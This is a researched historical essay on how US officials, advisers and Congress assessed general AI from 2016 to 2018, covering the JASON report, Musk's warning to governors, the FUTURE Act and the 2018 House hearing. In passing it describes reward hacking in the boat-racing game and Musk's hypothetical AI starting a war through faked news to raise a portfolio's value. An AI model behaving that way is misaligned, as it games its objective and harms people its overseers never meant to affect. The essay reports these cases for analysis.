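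Pentagon officials were keener on general AI than their advisers turned out to be. In the statement of work, they wrote that existing robots did reasonably well in narrow, orderly settings but badly in the open, uncertain ones that mattered most to the military. To build machines that could cope anywhere, they said, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". They then asked four questions meant to be answered yes or no.

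When asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of any kind, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress was still coming one domain at a time. On whether anyone could build elements of general intelligence that reason and plan in open settings, the panel replied that self-driving cars were managing on city streets, but that building them had not required general intelligence. It said scientists did not understand human social thinking well enough to design machines that users would trust, although it saw promise in machines that keep track of a user's goals. The last question concerned the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 and whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people want. The panel called the methods for this "immature".

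### How JASON separated AI from AGI

JASON described AI as several research fields, such as computer vision and robotics, that build machines for specific tasks. It described AGI as one small area within AI, whose researchers wanted a machine that could "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". The panel took this definition from Wikipedia and added that such a machine would sustain long-term goals and intent. Elsewhere, the panel said the machine would set its own goals.

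The addition is a problem because it may exclude dangerous systems. The White House had defined general AI in October 2016 by competence alone. A program that could do every scientist's and staff officer's job, but only when told to, would meet that definition but might not meet JASON's. It could still be as dangerous as Bostrom's paperclip maker, which doesn't choose its own goal either. So when JASON observed that no one was close to building a machine with a will of its own, it was addressing a different worry from Bostrom's.

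The distinction between AI and AGI was more useful for weapons. The Navy had an experimental drone, the X-47B, that could land on an aircraft carrier and refuel in the air by itself. South Korea had a sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot a person who got it wrong. JASON wrote that such systems were "not even a small step" towards AGI. The panel thought the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" might be confusing the public, because "autonomy" can mean either freedom of will or the ability to follow complicated rules without help.

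### Why JASON saw no revolution in AGI

The JASON panel called the period a "golden age" for AI and credited deep neural networks, which have many layers, with its progress. Google's error rate for recognising single spoken words had fallen from 23% to 8% in two years. But the panel wrote that "in the midst of an AI revolution", there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

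The panel's main reason was that special-purpose machines had passed earlier supposed tests of general intelligence. People once thought chess required subtle human strategy, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion mostly by searching positions very fast. The *New York Times* suggested that year that a computer victory at Go would be the real sign. AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with a great deal of search and practice, which the panel did not count as a breakthrough in general thinking. The panel also noted that networks usually needed many examples that people had labelled for the specific task, so success in one area did not carry over to the next.

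JASON also relied on expert opinion. It quoted a Stanford-based panel of AI researchers who had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". JASON was harsher, writing that to most computer scientists the claims of existential threat seemed "at best uninformed". The panel's finding was only about an imminent threat. Bostrom had never given a date, and Hawking, whom JASON quoted, had been talking about "full" artificial intelligence, so an expert who thought the danger was forty years away could agree with both the panel and Hawking.

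JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to give significant support instead to AI that helps people do their jobs better. Officials should track and fund the fastest-moving research, including deep learning, and give their researchers shared data and large groups of graphics chips, the processors used to train networks. They should also help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline, because JASON thought it was nowhere near one. The panel described a well-known experiment in which a network was 57.7% sure that a photograph showed a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that left the picture looking the same to a person, the network was 99.3% sure that it showed a gibbon. The panel wrote that nobody can know how a network with millions or billions of parameters will respond to every possible input.

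JASON dismissed existential fears, but it also told the Pentagon that AI was becoming very powerful, that it would be part of most future defence systems, and that no one could verify its behaviour. Someone worried about losing control of a much more capable system could have cited all three points in support.

### Evidence that cut the other way

The technical chapters of JASON's own report seem to weaken its reasoning about general AI. One chapter discusses a photograph of a street musician playing the accordion. A network could pick out the people, their poses and the partly hidden bench, but it could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON said there was "no clear, bright line" between the tasks that networks had mastered and the ones that people thought needed general intelligence. It added that it was "by no means impossible" that a large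 enough record of human activity would let a network discuss the tip bag plausibly. If so, more data and training might lead to broader ability without a separate breakthrough in AGI.

The need for labels was a weaker barrier than JASON's findings suggested. In its section on networks that handle sequences, JASON described training a language model on sentences, one word at a time. After several words, the network's internal state represents everything it has read so far, and engineers can use that state to translate the sentence or answer questions about it. The training needs no human labelling, because the correct answer at each step is the next word in the text. Yet JASON left this method out when it listed those that could replace labelled data "in special cases".

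JASON reported that networks became more accurate as engineers enlarged them and their training sets, and that hardware was the main limit on the size of both. Training took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> calculations. A single graphics chip doing 10<sup>13</sup> a second would need about a day for the smaller job and three years for the larger. Researchers typically used 8 to 16 chips and kept a run under two weeks. Doubling both the network and the data would quadruple the training time. The panel expected little help from better manufacturing, since each new generation of chips gave about 20% more calculations for the same energy, compared with 180% for earlier generations.

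An organisation could get past that apparent limit by buying more chips. A thousand chips, sharing the work perfectly, would finish the three-year job in a little over a day. JASON noted that leading research was moving to large organisations with "large farms" of chips, but did not consider what would happen if one of them spent a hundred times as much on a single network.

JASON knew that its judgments about which fields were stuck might be wrong, and noted that neural networks had been a "backwater" for years before they came to dominate AI. It described the machines of 2016 accurately, and a small budget was reasonable for what was then called AGI research. But it was wrong to suppose that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly", since large language models were later developed from it.

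The choice of speakers may have influenced the panel. Seventeen people briefed it over three days in June and July 2016, including Stuart Russell, whose talk was called "Prospects for General Intelligence". Most were academics or government research managers. Peter Norvig of Google was the only one from a company, and nobody came from OpenAI or from DeepMind itself, the two laboratories whose purpose was general AI. All the briefings were unclassified, and the panel heard nothing about the Pentagon's own development programmes.

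Other people stated JASON's conclusions more firmly than JASON had. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction", which goes further than anything JASON argued. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quoted Andrew Owen Martin, an AI analyst in Britain, who compared the pursuit of AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon. Max Tegmark, one of the founders behind the open letter, told Motherboard he agreed that existential threats were unlikely in the near term and wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson said officials read all JASON's reports and considered them carefully when deciding what to fund. Aftergood thought officials used them as a "reality check". It is unclear how much this report changed the department's spending on AGI.

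### Musk speaks to the governors

Elon Musk, whom JASON had quoted as an example of alarm, took his warnings about AI to state governors on 15 July 2017, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, where Tesla had built a battery factory, interviewed him on stage. Much of the session was about cars, energy and space.

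Musk told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned. He called it "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He argued that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs harm some people but not society as a whole. Governments normally set up a regulator after a disaster and years of resistance from industry, which he thought would be too late for AI. He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people".

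In his example, which involved no robots, someone might tell an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. The AI could buy shares in defence companies, bet against companies that sell consumer goods, and then start a war with faked news and emails. The owner asked for profit but forgot to rule out war, which makes this a version of Bostrom's argument that a governor could easily repeat.

The governors asked about jobs, and Musk replied that robots would be able to do everything better than people. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he had spent much of his time in office getting rid of regulations and was surprised that Musk wanted new ones before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the government should first set up an agency to find out what AI developers were doing, then write rules once it understood the situation. He expected companies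 to protest.

Ducey had identified the weakness in Musk's proposal. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had led MIT's AI laboratory, made a similar objection that month when he asked what present behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change. Musk had no list, but finding out what laboratories are doing is worthwhile even without one, and it was close to what Brockman had told the Senate and what White House officials had recommended the previous October. Unlike them, Musk wanted an agency with the power to act on what it learned. Governors were the wrong officials to ask, since they could decide whether self-driving cars used their roads but had little say over AI research. No state set up such an agency in response. Five days after Musk's appeal to the governors, the Chinese government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and from then on American officials could cite a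 competitor whenever regulation came up.

### The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act

Congress also considered studying AI before regulating it. On 12 December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act with colleagues from both parties, and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced it in the House. FUTURE stands for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution". The bill would have required the secretary of commerce to set up a committee of outside advisers from universities, companies, civil society and labour groups to study matters such as competitiveness, jobs, bias and legal responsibility. The committee would have reported to the secretary and Congress and had no power to regulate.

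Cantwell's bill defined artificial general intelligence. The nanotechnology law of 2003 had mentioned AI that exceeds human capacity without saying what that meant. The bill used most of the White House's wording from 2016, but it required a machine to match a person "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors", while the White House had mentioned only cognitive tasks.

The two extra adjectives make the definition much harder to meet. A machine that could do all of a chemist's or a programmer's work would not count as AGI if it were very bad at comforting a friend. This made no practical difference in a bill that only created a committee. But if a later law had attached duties to the term, a developer could have argued for years that its system fell short emotionally, however capable it was in other ways.

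Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019. In August 2018 Congress put the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, nearly unchanged, into the annual defence authorisation act, but left out the definition of AGI.

### The Foresight Institute asks about timelines

The Foresight Institute held a meeting in San Francisco on 10 August 2017 because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner. Christine Peterson had been running the institute, a nanotechnology group, when she gave Congress her timeline in 2003. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) records what the participants said.

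Twenty-two people took part, including Peterson. Most worked for organisations concerned with the risks of advanced technology, such as MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Tom Brown and Melody Guan came from Google's AI research group, and Durk Kingma came from OpenAI. Tom Kalil had been a senior official at OSTP under Obama, and Jim O'Neill had worked at the health department, but the list of participants includes no serving officials.

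Their estimates ranged from 0 to 80 years. The estimates of zero came from people who used the terms differently, some of whom argued that civilisation as a whole, people and machines together, was already a superintelligence. Many of the others gave significant probability to AGI within 25 years, before late 2042, but also gave considerable weight to later dates. They took seriously the chance that it would arrive in only 5 to 10 years, between 2022 and 2027. Duettmann gives no individual figures or average, so it is unclear how likely the group thought this was. The group was also self-selected, and some participants may have been repeating others' opinions, a problem they raised themselves.

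They explained the change with a comparison that is more informative than the numbers. Researchers had tended to think that AGI combined the difficulty of quantum gravity, an old physics problem that lacks a key insight, with that of building a living cell from scratch, which is so complicated that it is plainly many decades away. More of them now thought it might resemble building a quantum computer, where steady improvement of existing methods could plausibly succeed within a few decades, a possibility JASON had passed over. The group did less well on warning signs. It advised against judging progress towards AGI by progress in a single area such as language, but general-purpose systems first appeared in language.

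Participants disagreed about whether to hurry AGI development. One argument for speed was that computers keep improving, so a later AGI would start on more powerful hardware and might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene. The researcher Eric Drexler proposed instead automating research and other work with many separate AI services, which might make a single AGI agent unnecessary for a long time. Participants also disagreed about whether the world would be safer with one leading developer or several. A single leader would have time to slow down for safety, but its rivals would have reason to threaten it. Someone suggested that a leader might hack the runners-up to gain time, and others objected that this could set off a conflict.

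The participants were thinking chiefly of the governments of the United States and its allies, and China. They discussed a global council, an agreement to limit dangerous kinds of AI, and a joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. They also discussed a self-executing contract that would publish a country's secrets if it broke an agreement, though they noted that a bug or a hacker might set it off wrongly. Duettmann more modestly recommended that governments investigate near-term threats such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, fund safety organisations, and encourage cooperation for the common good rather than use adversarial language.

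### What Altman reportedly told intelligence officials

In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly met US intelligence officials and told them that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). The press reports of these remarks all draw on an article about Altman that the *New Yorker* published in April 2026.

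When the officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He reportedly made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that he never provided. Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project, and one of them later said it "was just being used as a sales pitch."

If this is accurate, it is a rare example of officials checking a developer's claim about general AI and rejecting it. But there is little public evidence for it. Kanchwala names no official or agency, gives only the year, and includes no meeting notes, written request for money, or reply from OpenAI to this particular allegation. Kanchwala also does not say what Altman had heard, or from whom. Kanchwala suggests that Altman may have exaggerated or invented the threat, but Altman may also have believed a rumour and repeated it too confidently. He had already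 used the phrase "Manhattan Project" in May 2015, when he proposed to Musk that they start one of their own for AI. Failing to find a secret project does not prove that there was none, though it was up to Altman to support the claim. China's published plan was real, but whether it aimed at AGI is a separate question.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, had presented ways to avoid a global AI arms race. Greg Brockman reportedly suggested that OpenAI instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another and perhaps start a bidding war. Staff called this the "countries plan". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates it to 2017 and quotes Hedley's summary of Brockman's apparent reasoning: "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?"

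Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Every government might prefer that nobody paid for a dangerous technology. But if Russia might pay, the United States would be taking a risk by refusing, and Russia could reason the same way, so OpenAI would collect from both. PC Gamer quotes Clark as saying that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

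OpenAI called that description of the discussions "ridiculous". It said people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging nations to cooperate, and that no one had taken such a plan seriously. Former employees disagree. According to PC Gamer, the magazine said it had reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. In September 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* reported that the *Atlantic* had also described an OpenAI plan involving the United States, China and Russia, this time for access to its future AGI.

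Some such conversation probably took place, because OpenAI half admitted it in its reply and two magazines have reported it. It is harder to judge how serious the conversation was, because Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in making the idea sound idle. The accounts also differ on whether governments would have paid to fund the company or to use its technology. None of this coverage shows that anyone at OpenAI proposed the plan to a foreign government.

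## June 2018: OpenAI tells Congress that general AI cannot be ruled out

On 26 June 2018, two subcommittees of the House Science Committee held a joint hearing on AI. General AI was on the agenda from the start, whereas in 2003 it had come up in the same committee only through a question from Brad Sherman. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018), a one-page staff memo, says that members would learn the difference between narrow and general AI, hear about research under way to advance AGI, and explore its "game-changing potential and implications".

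The committee invited four witnesses. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had testified to the Senate in 2016. Tim Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress and advises it. Fei-Fei Li was a Stanford computer scientist who also worked for Google and had created the ImageNet competition. She appeared as co-founder of AI4ALL, an education charity. Jaime Carbonell, who ran the language technologies institute at Carnegie Mellon University, had a medical emergency and could only send written testimony. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's printed record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), includes his statement and all four witnesses' later answers to written questions.

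Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened the hearing. She described AGI as intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks and said that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". She gave no source for this, though the White House had taken the same view in 2016. She quoted Elon Musk's warning to the governors and asked whether people might one day lose control of their machines. She thought the idea sounded far-fetched but was worth discussing. Her constituents, she said, were more concerned about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

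### OpenAI's definition of AGI

Brockman told the subcommittees that OpenAI used "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples of such work were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. He thought an AGI could also help with international disputes, city planning and "lawmaking or running countries".

This definition was much stricter than the one he had given the Senate, but easier to meet than the White House's, because a machine could fail at a large minority of jobs and still qualify. Unlike Senator Cantwell's bill, it required emotional and social behaviour only where paid work involved it.

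People can observe the result of an economic test without settling what intelligence is. But "most" could be measured by hours worked, number of jobs or total wages, and these would give different answers. Randy Weber, a Texas Republican who chaired the energy subcommittee, asked Brockman what counted as the most economically valuable work. Brockman acknowledged that the field had not agreed on a definition of AGI and offered more examples, including cleaning up disaster sites. He apparently meant to include physical labour.

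Which work counts as economically valuable can also change. When machines do a job cheaply, its price falls, and the work that people still do makes up a larger share of the economy's value. A machine could therefore take over most of the work people did in 2018 and still not outperform them at most of the work that remained valuable.

In his written testimony, Brockman treated narrow and general AI as two ends of a spectrum. He observed that engineers who wanted to solve harder problems had built more general learning systems, the opposite of what Lighthill had assumed in 1972. He attributed this to engineers supplying less knowledge by hand and letting the machine learn more by itself.

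### Data, computing power and algorithms

Brockman argued that AI systems depend on data, computing power and algorithms, and that shortages of data and computing power were easing quickly.

Brockman described two ways around the need for labelled data, which JASON had treated as a barrier. One was to train on unlabelled text, as OpenAI had just done with a language model that learned from 7,000 books. The other was to have computers generate the training data. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-against-five video game Dota 2. It learned by playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Brockman compared this with the lifetime play of 100 human professionals, at 12,000 hours each, although 180 years is closer to 130 such lifetimes.

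The language model was the first in OpenAI's GPT series, which led to ChatGPT. Brockman gave it one sentence in his spoken testimony, and no member asked about it. The game system got most of the attention, although it could only play Dota.

On computing power, he relied on OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which Dario Amodei and colleagues had published in May. *AI and compute* estimated the computing power used to train well-known AI systems and found that the amount used for the largest had been doubling every 3.5 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, would have given only a 12-fold increase, assuming a doubling every 18 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves these figures as first published.

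By OpenAI's estimates, training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017, took about 150 times as many calculations as the largest training runs in JASON's report. Better chips contributed to this growth, but a later version of OpenAI's study, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, attributed most of it to people finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

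Brockman expected the growth to continue for at least five more years, even without a breakthrough such as quantum computing. OpenAI was following more than 45 startups building AI hardware, most of them using proven technology.

He offered much less evidence about algorithms. He pointed out that modern AI used one core technique, the neural network, in a form devised in the 1980s. It had become useful mainly because computers were now fast enough to run large networks. On a difficult image-recognition test, the best accuracy had risen from 75% in 2011, before neural networks were used on it, to about 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for people. He assumed some "near-term improvements in algorithmic understanding" but did not quantify them.

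He said "we don't know" yet whether all this would be enough to produce AGI, but given the pace of progress "we can't confidently rule it out". He advised in writing against being too confident in either direction. He told Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, that this did not mean AGI was going to happen soon, and that forecasters would be "in a fog" for the next five years.

### Checking the numbers

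Brockman's figures are consistent with one another. A 300,000-fold rise takes a little over 18 doublings, or about 64 months at 3.5 months per doubling. Over the same period, doubling every 18 months gives a 12-fold rise, as OpenAI reported. But Brockman's "six years" was imprecise, because doubling every 3.5 months for 72 months would have produced growth of about 1.6 million times.

Another five years would add 17 more doublings and multiply training compute by roughly 145,000. Brockman illustrated the growth for the members with a phone battery that lasts a day. After the 300,000-fold growth since 2012, it would last 800 years, and after five more years of growth, 100 million years. These figures are about right, since 300,000 days is 821 years and 145,000 times that is 119 million years. He also told Lipinski that the total increase would be about ten orders of magnitude. This is also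 consistent with the two factors, which multiply to 43 billion.

The forecast is much less certain than the history. OpenAI later corrected the doubling time to 3.4 months, a change of about three days that raises the five-year forecast from 145,000 times to about 205,000. It also compared the past growth with a two-year Moore's law, which would have given a sevenfold rise. The researchers aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. If they had overestimated the last system by a factor of three and underestimated the first by as much, the doubling time would be a little over four months and the forecast would fall to about 17,000 times.

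Money was the bigger difficulty. OpenAI believed the largest training runs of the time used hardware that cost less than $10 million. If that hardware cost $5 million, 145,000 times as much would cost $725 billion at the same prices. The researchers estimated global spending on computer hardware at $1 trillion a year and concluded that absolute limits were "far away", but at the rate they described, the limits were about five years away. If computing became ten times cheaper in that time, as Moore's law would suggest, one training run would still need more than $70 billion of hardware.

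The researchers said that cost would eventually stop the growth in the number of chips and that physics would stop the improvement of each chip. They thought the trend might last several more years if the incentives were strong enough, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end in the short term. Brockman's forecast of "at least the next five years" was more confident. Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018) called the growth "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would follow if it continued. Training compute kept growing very quickly after 2018, though more slowly than Brockman expected.

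### From computing power to general intelligence

The forecast was about how many calculations people would pay for. Even if it had been exactly right, those calculations would have led to AGI only if more calculations made systems better at what they did, and if systems that kept improving this way also became general.

There was decent evidence that more computing improved performance. OpenAI wrote that it seemed to do so predictably "within many current domains", though it acknowledged that massive computing sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms. But there was very little evidence that more computing made systems general. The study's 300,000-fold increase runs from AlexNet, which labelled photographs, to AlphaGo Zero, which played Go. AlphaGo Zero was far better at Go than any person but could not have labelled a photograph, so the increase had not widened the range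 of tasks one system could do.

Brockman answered that the method was general. He wrote that a network that learned to recognise images at record levels could have learned speech instead, because what it learns depends on the data people show it. This was true, but a method that can learn any one task still falls somewhat short of a machine that can do most of them. The language model was better evidence, because a network trained on thousands of books on all sorts of subjects has learned something about more than one task. Brockman used it only to show that data was becoming less of a constraint.

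In an appendix to the study, the researchers also listed important results that had needed very little computing, which suggests that computing was not everything. One was Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design that large language models now use. By OpenAI's estimates, training the transformer took roughly one twenty-thousandth of the computing that AlphaGo Zero took.

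Brockman said only that AGI by 2023 could not be ruled out. The missing step would invalidate a prediction that AGI was coming by then, but to support his weaker claim he only had to show that nobody knew the step was impossible. That claim is consistent with a probability of 1% or 50%, and a legislator would want to treat those differently. No one asked him for a probability, just as no one had in the Senate.

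Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, found the argument persuasive. In the 1990s he had used neural networks to classify particle collisions, and during a recent government shutdown he had worked through part of a tutorial on Google's AI software. He said the algorithms were similar but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas.

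### GAO: "for decades if at all"

Persons, who spoke before Brockman, defined general AI as a system as intelligent as humans, or possibly more so. He told the subcommittees that it was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". He presented the distinction between narrow and general AI as the first of three insights from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a technology assessment published that March.

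For that assessment, GAO had brought 21 experts from companies, universities, government and non-profit groups to a forum in Washington on 6 and 7 July 2017. The National Academies helped choose them. They discussed AI in cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services, but general AI was not one of the subjects. GAO also interviewed other specialists, and two outside experts reviewed a draft.

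GAO's only judgment on the timeline was that "some observers believe that general AI is unlikely to be achieved for decades". It did not name the observers or cite a source. GAO used the phrase "forum participants" when more than one of the 21 participants had contributed to a point. It did not use that phrase here, so there is no sign that the forum reached this view or discussed it. In his spoken testimony, Persons left out "some observers" and added "if at all". When Comstock later asked him in writing about research towards AGI, he replied that the assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI".

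GAO did record one possible sign of progress toward general AI. A network trained on general photographs had learned to diagnose diabetic eye disease as well as human specialists, and it needed fewer medical images than usual because it built on its earlier training. Researchers had suggested this technique, called transfer learning, to the White House in 2016 as a sign that general AI was approaching, but GAO presented it as a way to save time and money.

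Lipinski noticed that Brockman and GAO disagreed and asked each of them why. Brockman said he did not know the report well enough to comment on it directly, although OpenAI had taken part in GAO's study. He repeated his argument about computing power and complained that much of the debate relied on emotion or intuition.

Persons complimented "Silicon Valley innovators who are upstarts" and agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were all improving together. But he said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about how fast general AI would come. He called the problems extremely complex and said human intelligence was much harder to mimic when nobody had properly defined or understood it. He added that GAO's experts expected AI to help people rather than replace them. Lipinski was short of time and interrupted to ask about jobs, which ended the exchange.

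Mild scepticism about the pace is much weaker than "decades if at all". His most serious reason is the point about defining intelligence, which would be a strong objection to writing an intelligent program by hand. It is a weaker objection to training one, because networks learned to recognise cats from examples even though nobody could write down a definition of a cat that a computer could use. OpenAI's economic definition was also a way of avoiding the problem. His point about helping people rather than replacing them concerns how people will use AI and has no bearing on when AGI will arrive. Persons did not dispute Brockman's figures or explain why another 145,000-fold increase would not be enough.

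Foster said GAO had assembled a good set of experts for its assessment, but that in AI even year-old opinions were "sort of dated". If the trend OpenAI described had held, the largest training run would have grown about tenfold since the forum met.

The two witnesses' views were logically compatible. Someone could think AGI unlikely for decades but still refuse to rule it out because they give it a 5% chance of arriving within five years. The witnesses disagreed about how to respond to a small chance. Brockman wanted the government to begin preparing because the consequences would be so large, while Persons wanted it to be "clear-eyed" about present risks and not to base its agenda on science fiction.

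### Carbonell and Li on the research

Carbonell, who had worked on AI for more than forty years, called AGI an "aspirational goal" that many researchers had not given up, though most of them expected to reach it by improving the components of intelligence first. He compared a person and a machine that have both learned to drive a car. The person can get into a small truck and manage after a few awkward moments. If engineers put the car's software into the truck, it would misjudge distances because the cameras were higher, and the truck would brake and turn differently from the car. In 2018, they would usually have had to retrain the software from scratch.

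Carbonell therefore regarded transfer learning as a small but important step towards AGI. He was also working on networks that would choose their own structure, because researchers still had to design one by hand for each task. He expected general AI to revive as such improvements were gradually combined, without a major change of method. He rejected equating AI with deep neural networks, since several earlier techniques had dominated the field and then fallen out of favour. He also listed "AI is impossible" among common myths, and noted that sceptics had once made this claim about chess and speech and now made it about AGI. He wrote that "time and much research will tell" whether AGI could be achieved. He gave no date, and members could not ask him for one at the hearing because he was absent.

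Li described the weaknesses of existing systems. A program in her laboratory had described a photograph of a statue of a man on a horse as a man riding a horse. Neural networks needed many labelled examples and had little grasp of the big picture or context. These points were accurate in 2018 and supported Persons's view. But most of her examples involved systems trained on labelled data, the method Brockman expected to matter less.

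Comstock asked in written questions whether AGI needed more research on human thinking, what the most effective path to it would be, and who should do the work. Li wanted computer scientists to collaborate with neuroscientists and psychologists but cautioned against making AGI the focus. She wrote that there was little agreement on whether distinguishing AGI from AI was necessary or even made sense, and that AI was already affecting finance, health care and the courts. This is a fair argument about priorities, but it does not help Congress judge whether Brockman was right.

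Brockman answered that the field was learning more from experiments than from theory and probably had many blind spots. He said progress would need universities' ideas, industry's resources and a startup's speed. He added that any institution developing advanced AI should have a structure that aligned it with humanity's interests, and that OpenAI, then a non-profit, had one. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money, much of it for computing.

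### Three dangers and the OpenAI Charter

Brockman spoke more openly about loss of control in the House than he had in the Senate. He said the core danger of AGI was rapid change, which might leave people in a bad situation before they realised where they were heading. He expected the world after AGI to differ more from the present than the present does from the 1500s.

He named three ways this could go wrong. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly. Malicious people might take over systems already in use. Or the economy might grow "in an out-of-control way for its own sake" without improving human lives.

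His best illustration of the first came in a written answer to Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. OpenAI had trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score, assuming it would learn to finish the race quickly. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. This was a real case of reward hacking, the problem Dario Amodei had illustrated with a hypothetical cleaning robot.

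On the second danger, Comstock asked whether cyberattacks using AGI could do more damage than recent data thefts from the credit agency Equifax and others. Persons replied that GAO had not studied the question. Brockman, who preferred to discuss "advanced AI" in general, wrote that it could make attacks more likely, harder to trace and easier for more people to carry out. He said the least about the third danger, asking in his written testimony whether everyone would remain a "meaningful actor" in society, or only people who owned a share in the technology. He did not mention human extinction, which Musk and Altman had both publicly worried about.

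Brockman had brought a copy of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that he said had taken two years of policy research. He described three of its four sections:

- **Long-term safety.** Any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right and avoid an uncoordinated race. If another project that was safety-conscious and shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would assist it rather than compete.
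- **Broadly distributed benefits.** AGI might be worth a hundred Microsofts or more. Beyond some point the returns should not belong only to a small group, because everyone else would have shared the risks.
- **Cooperative orientation.** Projects should regard each other as friendly competitors, and companies and, he hoped, governments should come together in some form before anyone built such a powerful system.

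OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was unusual for a laboratory, but it was easy to avoid keeping. As Brockman described it, OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival had the right values and was close enough to AGI, and no outsider could enforce the promise. He did not ask Congress to require anything similar of other developers.

He also warned that a military arms race would pressure countries to use an AGI before verifying that it was safe. He wrote that a more adversarial climate would make a good outcome less likely. If the accounts of the "countries plan" are accurate, he had suggested something close to the opposite inside OpenAI the year before.

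Because of the Charter, he also spoke about openness differently than he had in 2016. He told Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, that most core research was still public but that developers needed to think about results "that should not be shared". He said that, for now, each company decided this for itself.

### The request to measure progress

Brockman mainly recommended that the government start measuring progress in AI, so that people could plan from forecasts instead of intuition. He had asked the Senate for much the same thing. He now added that if several governments set up measurement teams, those teams would want to compare methods, which would give countries a practical way to begin cooperating on AI.

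Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked what such measurement would look like. Brockman thought existing agencies could do it. The Pentagon's innovation unit had already run a public contest on satellite images, and other agencies could set up standard environments for testing robots or offer prizes for solving an agency's particular problems. He was encouraged by talk of giving some of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that develops technical standards.

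These proposals were cheap and sensible, but they did not quite fit his argument. A contest on satellite images measures how well machines analyze satellite images. It was still unclear whether systems were becoming more general as their training compute grew. To find out, someone would have had to test each system on many unrelated tasks, year after year, and compare the results with the compute used to train it.

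OpenAI had chosen to measure computing because it was easier to count. Its researchers had worked mostly from published papers and checked many of the figures with the people who wrote them. They suspected that companies might already be training systems on a similar scale for their own products without publishing the work. A government could have asked companies to report their largest training runs, but Brockman did not propose this. He told Weber, "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline to this technology." If growth in computing was bringing AGI closer, as he had just argued, governments might have been able to change the timeline by limiting who could buy the chips.

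## What members of Congress asked in the 2018 hearings

Twelve members of the House questioned the witnesses on 26 June 2018. Most asked about subjects other than general AI, although committee staff had put it on the agenda and Brockman had just said that nobody could confidently rule it out.

The table sorts the members' questions by subject, based on the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. It counts a subject once for each member who raised it aloud with a witness, however many questions that member asked about it. It excludes opening statements, jokes, courtesies, and the questions that Bill Foster wanted witnesses to answer later in writing. Questions about AGI include those about its definition, its timing, or the chance of an AI catastrophe.

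| Subject | Count | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, education and skills | 7 | Bonamici, Comstock, Lipinski, McNerney, Palmer, Rohrabacher, Weber |
| Security, crime and misuse | 5 | Lesko, McNerney, Palmer (2), Veasey |
| Ethics and diversity | 4 | Bonamici, Esty (2), McNerney |
| Research and universities | 4 | Bonamici, Comstock, Foster, Tonko |
| AGI itself | 3 | Lipinski, Veasey, Weber |
| How government should organise itself | 3 | Foster, McNerney (2) |
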